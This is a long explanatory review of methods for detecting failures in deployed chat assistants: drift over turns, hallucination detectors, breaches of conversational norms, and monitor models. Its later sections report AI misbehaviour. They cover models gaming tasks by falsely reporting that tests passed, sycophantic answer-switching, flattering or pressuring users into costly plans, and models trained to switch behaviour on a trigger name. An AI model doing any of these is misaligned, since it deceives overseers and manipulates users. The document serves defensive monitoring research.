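In one experiment, models spent eight turns rewriting a passage as three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while the user's requests pushed them towards chattiness and personal anecdotes. In the other, they played shop or airline customers in τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, and had to keep pursuing the customer's goal. In both experiments, divergence fluctuated around a stable level and did not keep growing.

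Reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 of the customer-service conversations lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%, depending on the model. Another language model rated how well the simulated customers kept to their profile and goal, from 1 to 5. With the reminders, its average ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4.

To estimate the level at which divergence settles in the rewriting task, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to its changes:

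Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ

The expected change is zero at D* = −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so D* was 20.4. With reminders, it fell to 17.6. The paper describes such falls as consistent, but for Llama 3.1 70B the estimated D* rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders.

The paper interprets the negative values of b as evidence of a force that pulls the model back on course, but b would also be negative, at about −1, if divergence varied randomly around a fixed average, independently of earlier turns. The estimates without reminders range from −0.96 to −1.43. An eight-turn task also has only seven changes to fit. The results are evidence against runaway drift over eight turns, but they don't show what limits the drift or what would happen over eighty turns.

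Drift that levels off can still do harm. The simulated customers averaged less than 3 out of 5 before the reminders. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, accuracy fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 within 20 turns before levelling off. Once a conversation settles at a bad level, each turn looks much like the last, so a detector that compares neighbouring turns misses the problem. A CUSUM total with a fixed allowance keeps rising as long as the scores exceed that allowance.

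## Detecting hallucinations

A scope check misses the false physiotherapy limit because the reply is on topic. To catch the error, a detector needs either a document that states the correct limit or some sign in the model's behaviour that the answer is wrong.

### Why false answers look normal

As noted earlier, a false limit can share nearly all its words with the true one, so the two are likely to have similar hidden states. In *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, Park, Du and colleagues (2025) plotted Llama 3.1 8B's final hidden states for answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The true and false answers largely covered the same region. When they scored each answer by whether it was closer to a typical true answer or a typical false one, the AUROC was 0.52, barely better than guessing.

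The hidden states may still contain information about truth. In the same study, SAPLMA, a 2023 method that trains a small classifier on labelled answers, reached 0.78 on TruthfulQA. Unlike a distance measure, which uses every direction in the hidden states, a classifier can learn which directions matter.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that hidden states vary in 3,072 independent directions, and that false answers lie on average 2 standard deviations further along one of them than true answers. A probe that uses only that direction has an AUROC of 0.92, while the Mahalanobis distance from the average true answer has an AUROC of 0.51. With 30 directions, the distance would have an AUROC of about 0.63. A one-class detector that used only that direction would have an AUROC of 0.86, but the developer would need labelled answers to find it.

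### Checking an answer against a document

A detector can check whether a claim is faithful to a supplied document by testing whether the document entails it, without establishing whether the claim is true. An entailment model takes a passage and a claim, and estimates the probability that the passage entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither. A plan document that allows twenty sessions a year entails "You can have twenty sessions" and contradicts "Physiotherapy is unlimited". It neither entails nor contradicts the earlier claim about the clinic's Saturday opening, so that claim counts as unsupported.

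A long reply can contain one false claim among many correct ones, so a careful detector splits the reply into claims and scores it by the least supported one:

s = maxᵢ [1 − p(document entails claim i)]

As with combined probes, false alarms accumulate. If a check wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and these errors are independent, it will flag about 23% of faultless replies that contain five claims. The check also depends on the passage it uses. A claim looks unsupported if its support is on another page, and a false claim passes if it repeats an error in the document.

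Simpler checks compare the reply with a known correct answer. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) combined several of them to label LLaMA 2 7B's answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. The first rule accepts any reply that contains a reference answer. If the reference were "twenty sessions", the rule would accept "You aren't limited to twenty sessions". If the first rule fails, the second accepts a reply whose embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.72 to a reference. A reply that gives the wrong limit might also pass, since it shares most of its words with the correct one. For questions that the passage doesn't answer, only replies that say so are accepted.

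They also used Mistral 7B Instruct as a judge, giving it the passage, question and reply together and asking whether the passage fully supported the reply. This is a more flexible entailment check that can handle negation and paraphrase, but no human annotators reviewed the judge's verdicts.

### Agreement among repeated answers

When there is no document to check an answer against, a detector can sample several answers to the same question. Hallucinated answers will probably differ from one another. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, checks whether the extra answers support or contradict the original one. Lexical similarity is a simpler method that measures how many words the answers share, so it treats "twenty a year" and "up to 20 annually" as a disagreement.

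Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each entails the other. Both directions are necessary, because "You have twenty physiotherapy sessions" entails "You have some physiotherapy cover" but not the reverse. If pᵢ is the probability of group i, the score is

SE = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The simplest estimate of pᵢ is the share of answers in the group. Suppose that the insurance assistant answers the physiotherapy question ten times and says twenty sessions seven times, thirty twice and unlimited once:

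SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would score ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Ten identical answers score zero, the best possible score, even if the assistant has learned the wrong limit and repeats it every time.

The score also applies to the question, not to any particular reply. It would be 0.80 whether a member was told "twenty" or "unlimited", and it would still be 0.80 if "thirty" had been the majority answer. Semantic entropy can show uncertainty in the model's answers about physiotherapy limits, but it can't show which limit is right.

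Detecting hallucinations by checking whether a model's repeated answers agree requires enough answers for disagreement to appear. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, ten answers will all agree 35% of the time, and three answers will all agree 73% of the time. With three answers, an entropy score based on counts can take only three values (0, 0.64 and 1.10), which is too coarse to rank many questions.

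Reported results vary widely. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) gives semantic entropy an AUROC of 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, while Park and colleagues give it 0.69. Differences in labelling probably explain much of the gap. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli asked each question 20 times and put it in the correct class only if at least 18 answers resembled the reference, so a question with 15 right answers counted as a hallucination. Because every question in the correct class had nearly unanimous answers, these labels favour any method that measures agreement. Park and colleagues labelled single answers, which is closer to what an operator needs, because a member sees only one.

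### Comparing scores with those of correct answers

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli also propose a detector adapted from out-of-distribution detection. It treats questions that the model answers correctly as normal data and looks for questions whose scores are unusual in comparison. The four scores are semantic entropy, a variant that groups the answers differently, lexical similarity, and a spectral score computed from a graph of how similar the answers are.

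The detector first converts each score t to a p-value, using a calibration set of n correctly answered questions:

p = (1 + number of calibration questions that score at least t) / (1 + n)

With 999 calibration questions, of which 19 score at least as high as the new one, p is 20/1,000, or 0.02. Four scores provide four chances of a false alarm, so the detector sorts the p-values and holds each to a different limit. If K is the number of scores and α the desired false positive rate, it flags the question when, for any j, the j-th smallest p-value is at most

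(α / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)) × (j/K)

This leaves out a small safety margin. For α = 0.10 and K = 4, the limits are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. Suppose the p-values are 0.020, 0.022, 0.20 and 0.50. The smallest is above its limit of 0.012, but the second is below its limit of 0.024, so the detector flags the question. It would not have done so if only one of these two scores had been fairly unusual.

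The table shows recall at a false positive rate of 10% for Llama 3.1 8B. CoQA consists of conversational questions about a passage.

| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical similarity | 68% | 57% |
| Semantic entropy | 51% | 81% |
| Semantic entropy, other grouping | 66% | 87% |
| Spectral score | 63% | 86% |
| All four combined | 65% | 88% |

Combining the scores is sensible because lexical similarity was the best single score on CoQA but by far the worst on TriviaQA, and an operator would not know in advance which case applied.

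The method's false positive rate provably stays below α if the calibration set is large enough. The researchers concede that their 1,000 questions were too few for a strong guarantee, and in the experiments they adjusted the limits until the rate was 10%. The detector also needs reference answers to establish which questions the model answered correctly, so its normal data take more work to collect than the unlabelled conversations that Pan's approach starts from. Because all four scores measure agreement, the detector misses confident errors, as semantic entropy does.

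### Measuring doubt at each token

Comparing repeated answers multiplies the compute needed for every reply. It also works poorly for mathematics, because two correct solutions can take different routes. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (February 2026), Liu, Pourreza and colleagues instead measure the model's uncertainty while it writes a single answer.

They treat the choice of the next token as a classification problem with one class per token. Each token v has a weight vector w_v and a bias b_v, and its score is w_v · z + b_v, where z is the model's final hidden state. The token with the highest score is the model's first choice. The boundary between two tokens a and b is where their scores are equal, and the distance from z to that boundary is

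D = |(w_a − w_b) · z + b_a − b_b| / ‖w_a − w_b‖

Suppose w_a = (1, 0), w_b = (0, 1) and there are no biases. Token a has the higher logit at both z = (3, 1), where D is 1.41, and z = (2.1, 1.9), where D is only 0.14. In the second case, a slight change in z would have produced token b.

The researchers' main score, fDBD, averages these distances over the most likely alternative tokens and divides the result by the distance from z to the average hidden state in training. It then averages this value over the whole answer, and a low result suggests a hallucination. Outsiders can't compute the training average, so the researchers replace it with the point where the scores of all tokens are as equal as possible, which is the origin for Llama 3.2 3B. A second score, NCI, measures how closely z aligns with the weight vector of the highest-scoring token.

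These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.2 3B on three reasoning tests:

| Detector | Answers used | CSQA (common sense) | GSM8K (maths) | AQuA (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fDBD | 1 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| NCI | 1 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Perplexity | 1 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 3 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 3 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

fDBD adds about 2% to the time per token, so it is a cheap improvement on perplexity. Its lead over semantic entropy is less certain, because three answers may be too few for semantic entropy to work well. Liu and colleagues also warn that the advantage of their scores can shrink on data like TriviaQA, where an answer is only a few tokens long.

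The method measures how close the model came to choosing another word. Although it comes from out-of-distribution detection, it doesn't compare the answer with normal conversations. It flags an answer when the model gives similar probabilities to "twenty" and "20", even though they mean the same thing, and it may miss a false limit that the model has learned to state with high probability.

### Probes trained on true and false answers

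A supervised probe can learn to detect confident errors if the labelled answers include some and their hidden states differ from those of correct answers. The simplest such probe is the logistic probe described earlier, with y = 1 for a false answer.

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) tries to improve a probe that detects hallucinations from the model's hidden states. It inserts a few extra embeddings into the model's input, usually at the beginning, and trains them together with the probe while leaving the model unchanged. The embeddings act like a numerical instruction that makes the hidden states more useful to the probe. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, this raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.86 on TriviaQA, from 0.78 to 0.84 on GSM8K and from 0.70 to 0.73 on MedQA, a medical exam. However, embeddings at the beginning change every later hidden state, so the operator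 has to run the conversation through the model a second time.

The probe also worked before the model had written its answer. In eight of nine combinations of model and data set, this pre-answer version outperformed an ordinary linear probe given the finished answer. An operator could use it to pass risky questions to a person. But the result also suggests that such probes may largely detect difficult questions. If so, they would struggle, like semantic entropy, to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

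Neither kind of probe worked well on unfamiliar data. Mrykhin and Malykh trained probes for Gemma 3 12B on two of the data sets and tested them on the third. The linear probe's AUROCs were 0.51 to 0.57, and the improved probe's were 0.52 to 0.63. A probe trained on trivia therefore probably won't work on questions about an insurer's plans.

Probes can also detect when a document doesn't support an answer, because the hidden states reflect both the document and the answer. Salehmohamed and colleagues trained five probes on their Mistral judge's verdicts and tested them on 5,000 new answers. A probe that averaged the hidden states over all layers and tokens had an AUROC of 0.74, and a small transformer that processed each layer separately before combining them reached 0.86. The probes took under 7 milliseconds, while writing an answer took 4.3 seconds.

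These figures measure agreement with Mistral, including any mistakes it made. The probes may also have learned to recognise unanswerable questions without checking the answers. They could score well this way because almost any specific answer to such a question lacks support. Separate results for answerable and unanswerable questions would settle this, but the paper does not give them.

### A few labels and many unlabelled answers

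An operator has plenty of unlabelled answers in its logs, and Park and colleagues found a way to use them. Their method, the Truthfulness Separator Vector (TSV), adds one trainable vector v to every token's hidden state at a middle layer of the model:

h ← h + λv

The constant λ sets the strength of the change. The later layers process the altered states as usual, and training adjusts v until true and false answers form separate clusters in the final layer. A new answer's score depends on which cluster it is closer to. The operator applies v only when checking an answer, so v doesn't affect what the chatbot writes.

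Training starts with 32 labelled answers for TruthfulQA and 64 for each of the other data sets. The method then assigns provisional labels to the unlabelled answers so that the share marked false matches the share in the labelled sample. It keeps the 128 most confident labels and trains again. On TruthfulQA, 95% of those 128 labels were correct. Matching the shares is only appropriate if the labelled answers are a random sample. If an insurer labelled only answers from complaints, the method would mark far too many of the unlabelled answers as false.

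The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B. HaloScope, from 2024, trains on unlabelled answers alone.

| Method | Training labels | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ (science) | NQ Open (web searches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | none | 0.706 | 0.762 | 0.761 | 0.627 |
| SAPLMA | all | 0.782 | 0.837 | 0.773 | 0.628 |
| TSV | 32 or 64 | 0.842 | 0.840 | 0.858 | 0.761 |
| TSV | all | 0.855 | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.780 |

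With 32 labels, TSV's AUROC on TruthfulQA came within 0.013 of the fully labelled version's. Most of that performance came from the vector and the labels, since the AUROC was already 0.809 before the researchers added unlabelled answers. They also set aside 100 question-and-answer pairs for validation, so TSV really needs closer to 130 labels. That is still a small fraction of the 3,200 examples Zhou and colleagues used for their hallucination classifier.

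TSV also transferred better than the probes above. It scored 0.798 on TriviaQA when trained on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.840 when trained on TriviaQA itself. However, both data sets consist of short factual questions, so this was an easier test than moving from trivia to medicine.

### Answers that leak into the test

A detector can also score well because the test reveals the answer. In *PARALLAX* (May 2026), Hussain and Kantarcioglu checked six data sets for this flaw. In four of them (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions), the text the model reads contains both a correct answer and a hallucinated one. A detector that uses the model's hidden states could then succeed by picking up differences in wording rather than anything about what the model knows.

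The control for measuring the problem never uses the model. It turns each answer into a list of word counts, gives rare words more weight, and computes the cosine similarity between the hallucinated answer and the reference. Its AUROC on HaluEval was 0.98.

The control's formula gives one number per pair of answers, and the paper doesn't explain how that number ranks the correct answer against the false one. The control also uses the reference answer, which a working detector wouldn't have. But the model's input contains the reference too, so the hidden states could carry the same information. The most direct evidence is a second test of DRIFT, the researchers' own probe, whose AUROC on HaluEval was 0.96 with the leaked answers and 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely.

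The other two data sets have no leaked answers. RAGTruth contains answers based on retrieved passages, and human experts checked these answers for unsupported claims. HaluBench covers questions from several fields, and its labels come from an automated judge.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran all 22 methods on Llama 3.3 70B. They ran only four methods on the other 11 models, using TruthfulQA and HaluBench. The table gives the AUROCs of seven methods and the control on Llama 3.3 70B.

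| Method | HaluEval | MedHallu | Legal | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Answer expectation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Perturbation contrast | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
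| HaloScope | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Text control | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.69 | n/a | 0.77 |

DRIFT averages the hidden states at each of four upper layers and gives a logistic probe the differences between these averages. A version that concatenated the layers' states did just as well, so the differences add little. Across all 12 models, DRIFT and SAPLMA both averaged 0.88 on HaluBench, while SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.56.

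Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that only supervised probes on the upper layers are consistently reliable detectors, that most other methods perform close to chance, and that no method works on RAGTruth.

### Problems with PARALLAX's numbers

The researchers write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their own table gives 0.78 for activation variance, a probe on how much the hidden states vary across ten answers, and 0.39 for another probe, PRISM. With 100 held-out answers, a detector that guessed would score between about 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of tests, so 0.78 is unlikely to be luck. Either the table contains an error or activation variance did work on RAGTruth.

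The control's results are inconsistent as well. The researchers put its score at about 0.50 on data without leaked answers, but the table lists 0.77 on HaluBench and no value for RAGTruth. They also report that DRIFT beats the control on HaluBench by 0.144, which implies a control score of 0.77, so the table is probably right. Wording alone is therefore fairly predictive on HaluBench, which makes the probes' 0.91 less impressive than it looks. The best single detector also did about as well with 20 training examples as with the full set, another sign that HaluBench is easy.

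DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu also differs between the main table (0.55) and an appendix (0.89). Activation variance scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA, which the researchers attribute to the model repeating myths with confidence, so that false answers vary less than true ones. But they describe this detector as a trained probe, which should have learned from the labels that low variance indicated a false answer. Their explanation would make sense for a fixed rule that treats high variance as suspicious.

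The temperature setting may be a simpler explanation for the poor results from repeated answers. The appendix states that the researchers used a temperature of 0 for all generation, which makes a model always choose the most likely token. If they did this for the repeated answers too, the ten answers would have been nearly identical, and their agreement would have been useless for detecting hallucinations. INSIDE, which depends on variation between answers, scored exactly 0.50 on four of the six data sets, as one would expect if the answers did not vary.

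Leaked answers exist regardless of these figures, and the drop from 0.96 to 0.62 is a good reason to distrust high scores on HaluEval. The ranking of the 22 methods is much less trustworthy.

### A second comparison

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) provide a useful check in *OpenHalDet*, published a month later. They tested 16 detectors on 17 data sets with four Llama and Qwen models of between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Each model wrote its own answers, and GPT-4o mini labelled them by comparison with the reference answers. They generated five answers for methods that need repeated answers, using a temperature of 1, which allows real variation.

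The table shows AUROCs averaged over the four models.

| Detector | Question answering | Maths | RAGTruth | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| MIND | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Perplexity | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment) | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

These results support PARALLAX on supervised probes, since SAPLMA is at or near the top in every column. It did best on software tool use, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.93. The results contradict PARALLAX on RAGTruth, where MIND reached 0.84 with Qwen3 14B and PRISM reached 0.80 with Llama 3.1 8B. They also contradict the claim that methods without truth labels barely work. MIND, which trains a probe without human labels, matched SAPLMA here but scored between 0.48 and 0.67 in PARALLAX's own reimplementation.

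Differences in the RAGTruth tests may explain part of the disagreement. *PARALLAX* used answers that experts had labelled for the original 2024 data set, so Llama 3.3 was apparently processing text that other models had written. Mrykhin and Malykh found that a probe generally works best on answers from its own model. The human experts may also have marked subtler errors than GPT-4o mini did, which would make *OpenHalDet*'s version easier.

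More access to the model did not guarantee a better detector. With Llama 3.2 3B, methods that use token probabilities averaged 0.665 across the benchmark, and those that use hidden states averaged 0.659. Among the hidden-state methods, MIND scored 0.75 and the older CCS scored 0.57, so the choice of method matters more than the type of access.

The studies agree that probes transfer badly between unlike data sets. DRIFT scored 0.52 on RAGTruth after training on HaluBench, and 0.31 on HaluBench after training on RAGTruth. Mrykhin and Malykh's August 2026 results show the same weakness in a newer design.

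Neither *PARALLAX* nor *OpenHalDet* includes a separate entailment check against the supplied passage, although that is the obvious way to test an answer in RAGTruth. Their results show how well a detector can do from the model's answers, probabilities and hidden states. An insurer that has the plan document can check the physiotherapy limit against it, and would need a probe mainly for claims the document doesn't cover.

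## Detecting breaches of conversational norms

A detector cannot tell from plan documents whether an assistant flattered a member into buying the most expensive plan, so it needs a norm to compare the reply with. Such norms include general principles of conversation, social conventions, and rules written by a developer or operator.

### Turning norms into questions

The best-known general principles of conversation come from the philosopher H. P. Grice, who argued in 1975 that people in conversation cooperate and expect others to do the same. *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (2023) lists nine of his maxims in four categories: quantity, quality, relation and manner. In *Language Models in Dialogue* (2024), Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues reworded the four categories as requirements for an AI's replies. They added benevolence, which rules out rudeness and harm, and transparency,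 which requires a speaker to admit the limits of what it knows and can do.

An annotator or a prompted judge could apply these norms by asking the following questions. The examples of breaches are invented.

| Norm | Question about the reply | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Does it give enough information, without unnecessary detail? | Asked how many sessions a plan covers, the assistant says "A limited number" |
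| Quality | Is it true, supported by evidence and consistent with what the speaker knows? | "Physiotherapy is unlimited" |
| Relation | Does it address what the user said, without an unnatural change of subject? | Asked about a rejected claim, the assistant lists gym discounts |
| Manner | Is it clear, well organised and suited to this reader? | The assistant explains a deductible to a new member in actuarial terms |
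| Social convention | Is it polite? | "As I have already told you twice" |
| Operator's written rule | Does it follow the rule? | The assistant recommends a plan when the rule allows it only to describe plans |

Breaches of Grice's maxim of quality (be truthful) overlap with hallucination, and breaches of his maxim of relation (be relevant) overlap with going off topic. But a reply can be true and on topic and still be useless. In an example from *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (2025), a speaker who is asked how they prefer their pancakes answers "On a plate".

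Miehling and colleagues acknowledge that some critics find the maxims too vague to be useful, while others doubt that they apply when the speakers' goals conflict. The second objection matters for a sales pitch, since the insurer may want to sell more cover than the member needs.

*Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026), a study of replies to questions from Reddit, gives some idea of how vague the maxims are in practice. Llama 3.1 8B judged whether each reply followed each maxim, and two annotators then checked the model's labels for 150 replies.

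| Maxim | Labels annotator 1 accepted | Labels annotator 2 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 94% | 92% |
| Quantity | 71% | 82% |
| Manner | 71% | 84% |
| Relation | 51% | 73% |

The result for quality is less impressive than it looks, because the judge assessed only whether a reply seemed genuine and reliable, not whether it was true. For relation, the figures imply that the annotators disagreed on roughly a quarter of the labels. A stronger judge might make fewer mistakes, but it couldn't agree with both annotators on those labels.

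### Replies that stop a conversation

Dialogue breakdown detection is an older task that doesn't require naming the norm. The goal is to judge whether a person could easily carry on the conversation after the system's latest reply. *The Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge*, by Higashinaka, Funakoshi and colleagues, describes a 2015 contest based on Japanese chats between people and a chatbot. In its example, the chatbot says that it's nice to go shopping alone and, two messages later, that it's fun to go with somebody.

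Annotators imagined themselves as the user and gave each of the chatbot's replies one of three labels:

- **not a breakdown**, if it was easy to continue the conversation
- **possible breakdown**, if it was difficult to continue smoothly
- **breakdown**, if it was difficult to continue

Thirty members of the public labelled each reply in the test set. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was only 0.20, or 0.27 with the two breakdown labels merged. With merged labels, two randomly chosen annotators would agree on about 66% of replies, compared with 53% by chance. The organisers therefore treated the majority label as correct and also scored detectors on how well they predicted the split among annotators.

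Two papers tested language models on a later edition of the challenge, with the two breakdown labels merged. *Detect, Explain, Escalate* (Ghassel, Li and Zhu, 2025) compared many models and prompts. *ChatChecker* (Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné, 2025) gave GPT-4o a list of error types to look for.

| Detector | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no examples (Ghassel and colleagues) | 82.7% | 81.3% |
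| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four examples (Ghassel and colleagues) | 84.0% | 71.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned (Ghassel and colleagues) | 81.5% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o with error types (Mayr and colleagues) | 66.9% | 84.2% |

Ghassel and colleagues' highest scores, 85.5% in English and 89.0% in Japanese, came from random subsets containing a tenth of the data. The 89.0% isn't comparable with the figures in the table, because the accuracy and F1 scores for the Japanese subset imply that at least two thirds of its replies were breakdowns, compared with about half in the full set.

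On English, GPT-4o's F1 of 0.76 is lower than the 0.79 a detector would get by flagging every reply. GPT-4o's precision of 0.716 and recall of 0.818 imply that about 65% of the replies were breakdowns, so flagging every reply would be about 65% accurate. The prompt probably doesn't explain the low score. Mayr and colleagues also tried an earlier prompt from Ghassel's team and got 65.2%, while Ghassel and colleagues report 81.4% for GPT-4o without examples. The teams may have prepared the data differently.

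Callers' behaviour can also provide the labels. Ghassel and colleagues used a set of 13,524 customer service calls, in which a call counted as a breakdown if the caller hung up late in the conversation or was forwarded to someone else. The best model, GPT-4o with four examples, was 77.7% accurate, compared with about 67% for predicting that every call would go well. The models had only summaries of what each speaker intended, which may have hidden signs of frustration.

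A breakdown label also gives little information about what went wrong. When GPT-4o named the types of error in 2,200 Japanese breakdowns, its list exactly matched the annotators' list 18.8% of the time and shared at least one type with it 53.4% of the time. Some breaches don't cause a breakdown, such as flattery, which is easy to reply to.

### Flattery, pressure and loss of persona

To detect flattery, a judge can check for praise that nothing in the conversation supports, or agreement that appears only after the user has given an opinion. Pawar and colleagues' judge checked for a related cue, validation of the user. Two annotators accepted 83% and 87% of its validation labels, the lowest rates for any of the nine human-like cues they checked. But validation isn't necessarily a fault. "That sounds frustrating" may be the right response to a member whose claim has failed, so the judge should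 also assess whether the praise or sympathy is deserved.

An operator can test directly for undue agreement by asking the question again without the user's opinion. If the answer changes, the opinion probably influenced the first answer. The test requires a second reply, and random variation between replies can cause false alarms.

Pressure on the user is easier to see over several turns. An assistant may reasonably mention the most expensive plan once, but not a third time after the user has said no. A detector can count recommendations made after a refusal and look for false urgency or missing alternatives. An operator can also compare conversations. If the assistant recommends the most expensive plan to 80% of users, including most of those who asked for the cheapest, it is steering them, even if each reply seems harmless.

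Loss of persona means that the model stops behaving as its assigned character or role. A detector can check the reply for a different name, tone or employer, or for claims that don't fit the role. Olive's stories about its mother are such claims if Woolworths meant Olive to be recognisably a machine. Pawar and colleagues used a judge to detect claims of personal history and relationships, and the annotators accepted 99% to 100% of its labels. However, such claims were rare, so most of those labels may have been for easy cases that contained no such claim.

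Tone and goals are harder to check than explicit claims, because a model can drift from its persona without contradicting it in any single sentence. The low ratings that Dongre and colleagues' simulated customers received measure this subtler drift.

### How often prompted judges miss faults

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 22 language models as judges of misbehaviour. Their benchmark, published in January, contains 1,505 pairs of responses to the same task, one acceptable and one not. The faults fall into three groups:

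- **Rule violations** include complying with harmful requests and writing insecure code.
- **Sycophancy** means switching to a wrong answer that the prompt suggests, for example with "I am certain that the answer is D". Yang and colleagues kept a case only if the same model answered correctly without the suggestion.
- **Gaming** means exploiting a loophole in the task, such as falsely reporting that tests passed when the system trusts the model's own report.

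The table shows the share of faults that four of the judges missed, followed by their false positive rate.

| Judge | Rule violations | Sycophancy | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% / 40% | 24% / 18% | 21% / 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% / 47% | 33% / 21% | 10% / 65% |
| Qwen3 14B | 14% / 52% | 49% / 14% | 38% / 47% |
| GPT-4o mini | 49% / 29% | 29% / 25% | 18% / 50% |

The two rates add up to 100% for a judge that guesses, however often it raises an alarm. On gaming the total was between 68% and 85%, so these judges were only moderately better than guessing. Three of the four did best on sycophancy, where their totals were lowest. This may be partly because every sycophantic response ended in a wrong answer, so a judge could do well by solving the problem itself. Solving the problem would not help a judge spot a compliment attached to a correct physiotherapy limit.

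Some of the false alarms on rule violations may have been justified. For harmful requests, Yang and colleagues used pairs of responses from an older data set in which people had chosen the better one, and the better response may still have been bad.

Asking judges to quote evidence mostly made them flag more replies. Gemini's overall miss rate fell from 15% to 7%, but its false positive rate rose from 36% to 58%. Even without the request for evidence, false positives would overwhelm an operator if faults were rare. If 1% of replies were sycophantic, then at Gemini's rates in the table, only about 4% of the replies it flagged would be sycophantic.

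Training a judge on labelled faults helped it detect those faults but did not reliably help it detect others. Fine-tuning a small Qwen3 model on insecure code cut its miss rate for that fault from 59% to zero, with a false positive rate of 3%. However, its miss rate for gaming in code rose from 49% to 86%. After fine-tuning on the full training set of 153,581 examples, the model missed 70% of gaming in code.

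### Rare is not the same as wrong

One-class detectors don't need labelled faults, but they treat whatever is common in the fitting data as normal. Suppose 30% of an assistant's stored replies open with undeserved praise. A one-class SVM fitted to all the stored replies with ν = 0.05 can exclude at most 5% of them, so it would catch at most 5/30, or 17%, of the flattering ones. More generally, if replies with a given fault make up a share q of the fitting data, recall on that data can't exceed ν/q.

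A detector that judges replies by how common they are can miss breaches and flag appropriate replies. Earlier dialogue models said "I don't know" so often that *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity* (2020) treats it as a breach of the maxim of quantity, but a detector fitted to their conversations would have classed it as normal. Miehling and colleagues observe that newer models rarely say it, even when they should, so a detector fitted to these models' conversations might flag an honest "I don't know" as unusual.

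The developer could remove bad habits from the data before fitting the detector, but would need people or a classifier to recognise them. If the developer instead used conversations with well-trained human staff, the detector might flag the assistant just for writing like a language model.

### A model that switches between Alice and Bob

A detector might flag a change in a model's behaviour even if it can't identify a bad habit. EleutherAI, an AI research organisation, tested this in a 2023 study by training models to answer accurately when the prompt named Alice and to use an unreliable shortcut when it named Bob. A detector fitted only to easy questions that named Alice had an average AUROC of 0.95 in telling hard questions that named Bob from those that named Alice.

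That detector could succeed by recognising the name. For a harder test, the researchers gave each character 16 names and used different ones for fitting and testing. On Mistral 7B, the Mahalanobis distance between hidden states had an average AUROC of 0.87 in this test. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) instead reports 0.82. Another method reached 0.94 by also using the unlabelled test questions and looking for directions in which they varied more than the fitting data. An operator could apply this method to a day's logs, but it wouldn't catch the first bad reply as it happened.

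Bob's shortcut sometimes gave the right answer. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.87 on questions where Alice and Bob agreed and 0.86 where they didn't. The detector had learned to recognise Bob's way of answering, whether or not the answer was wrong. Such a detector could give early warning of a change in behaviour, but somebody would still have to decide whether the change was bad.

The results were much worse on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows average AUROCs over the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried.

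| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
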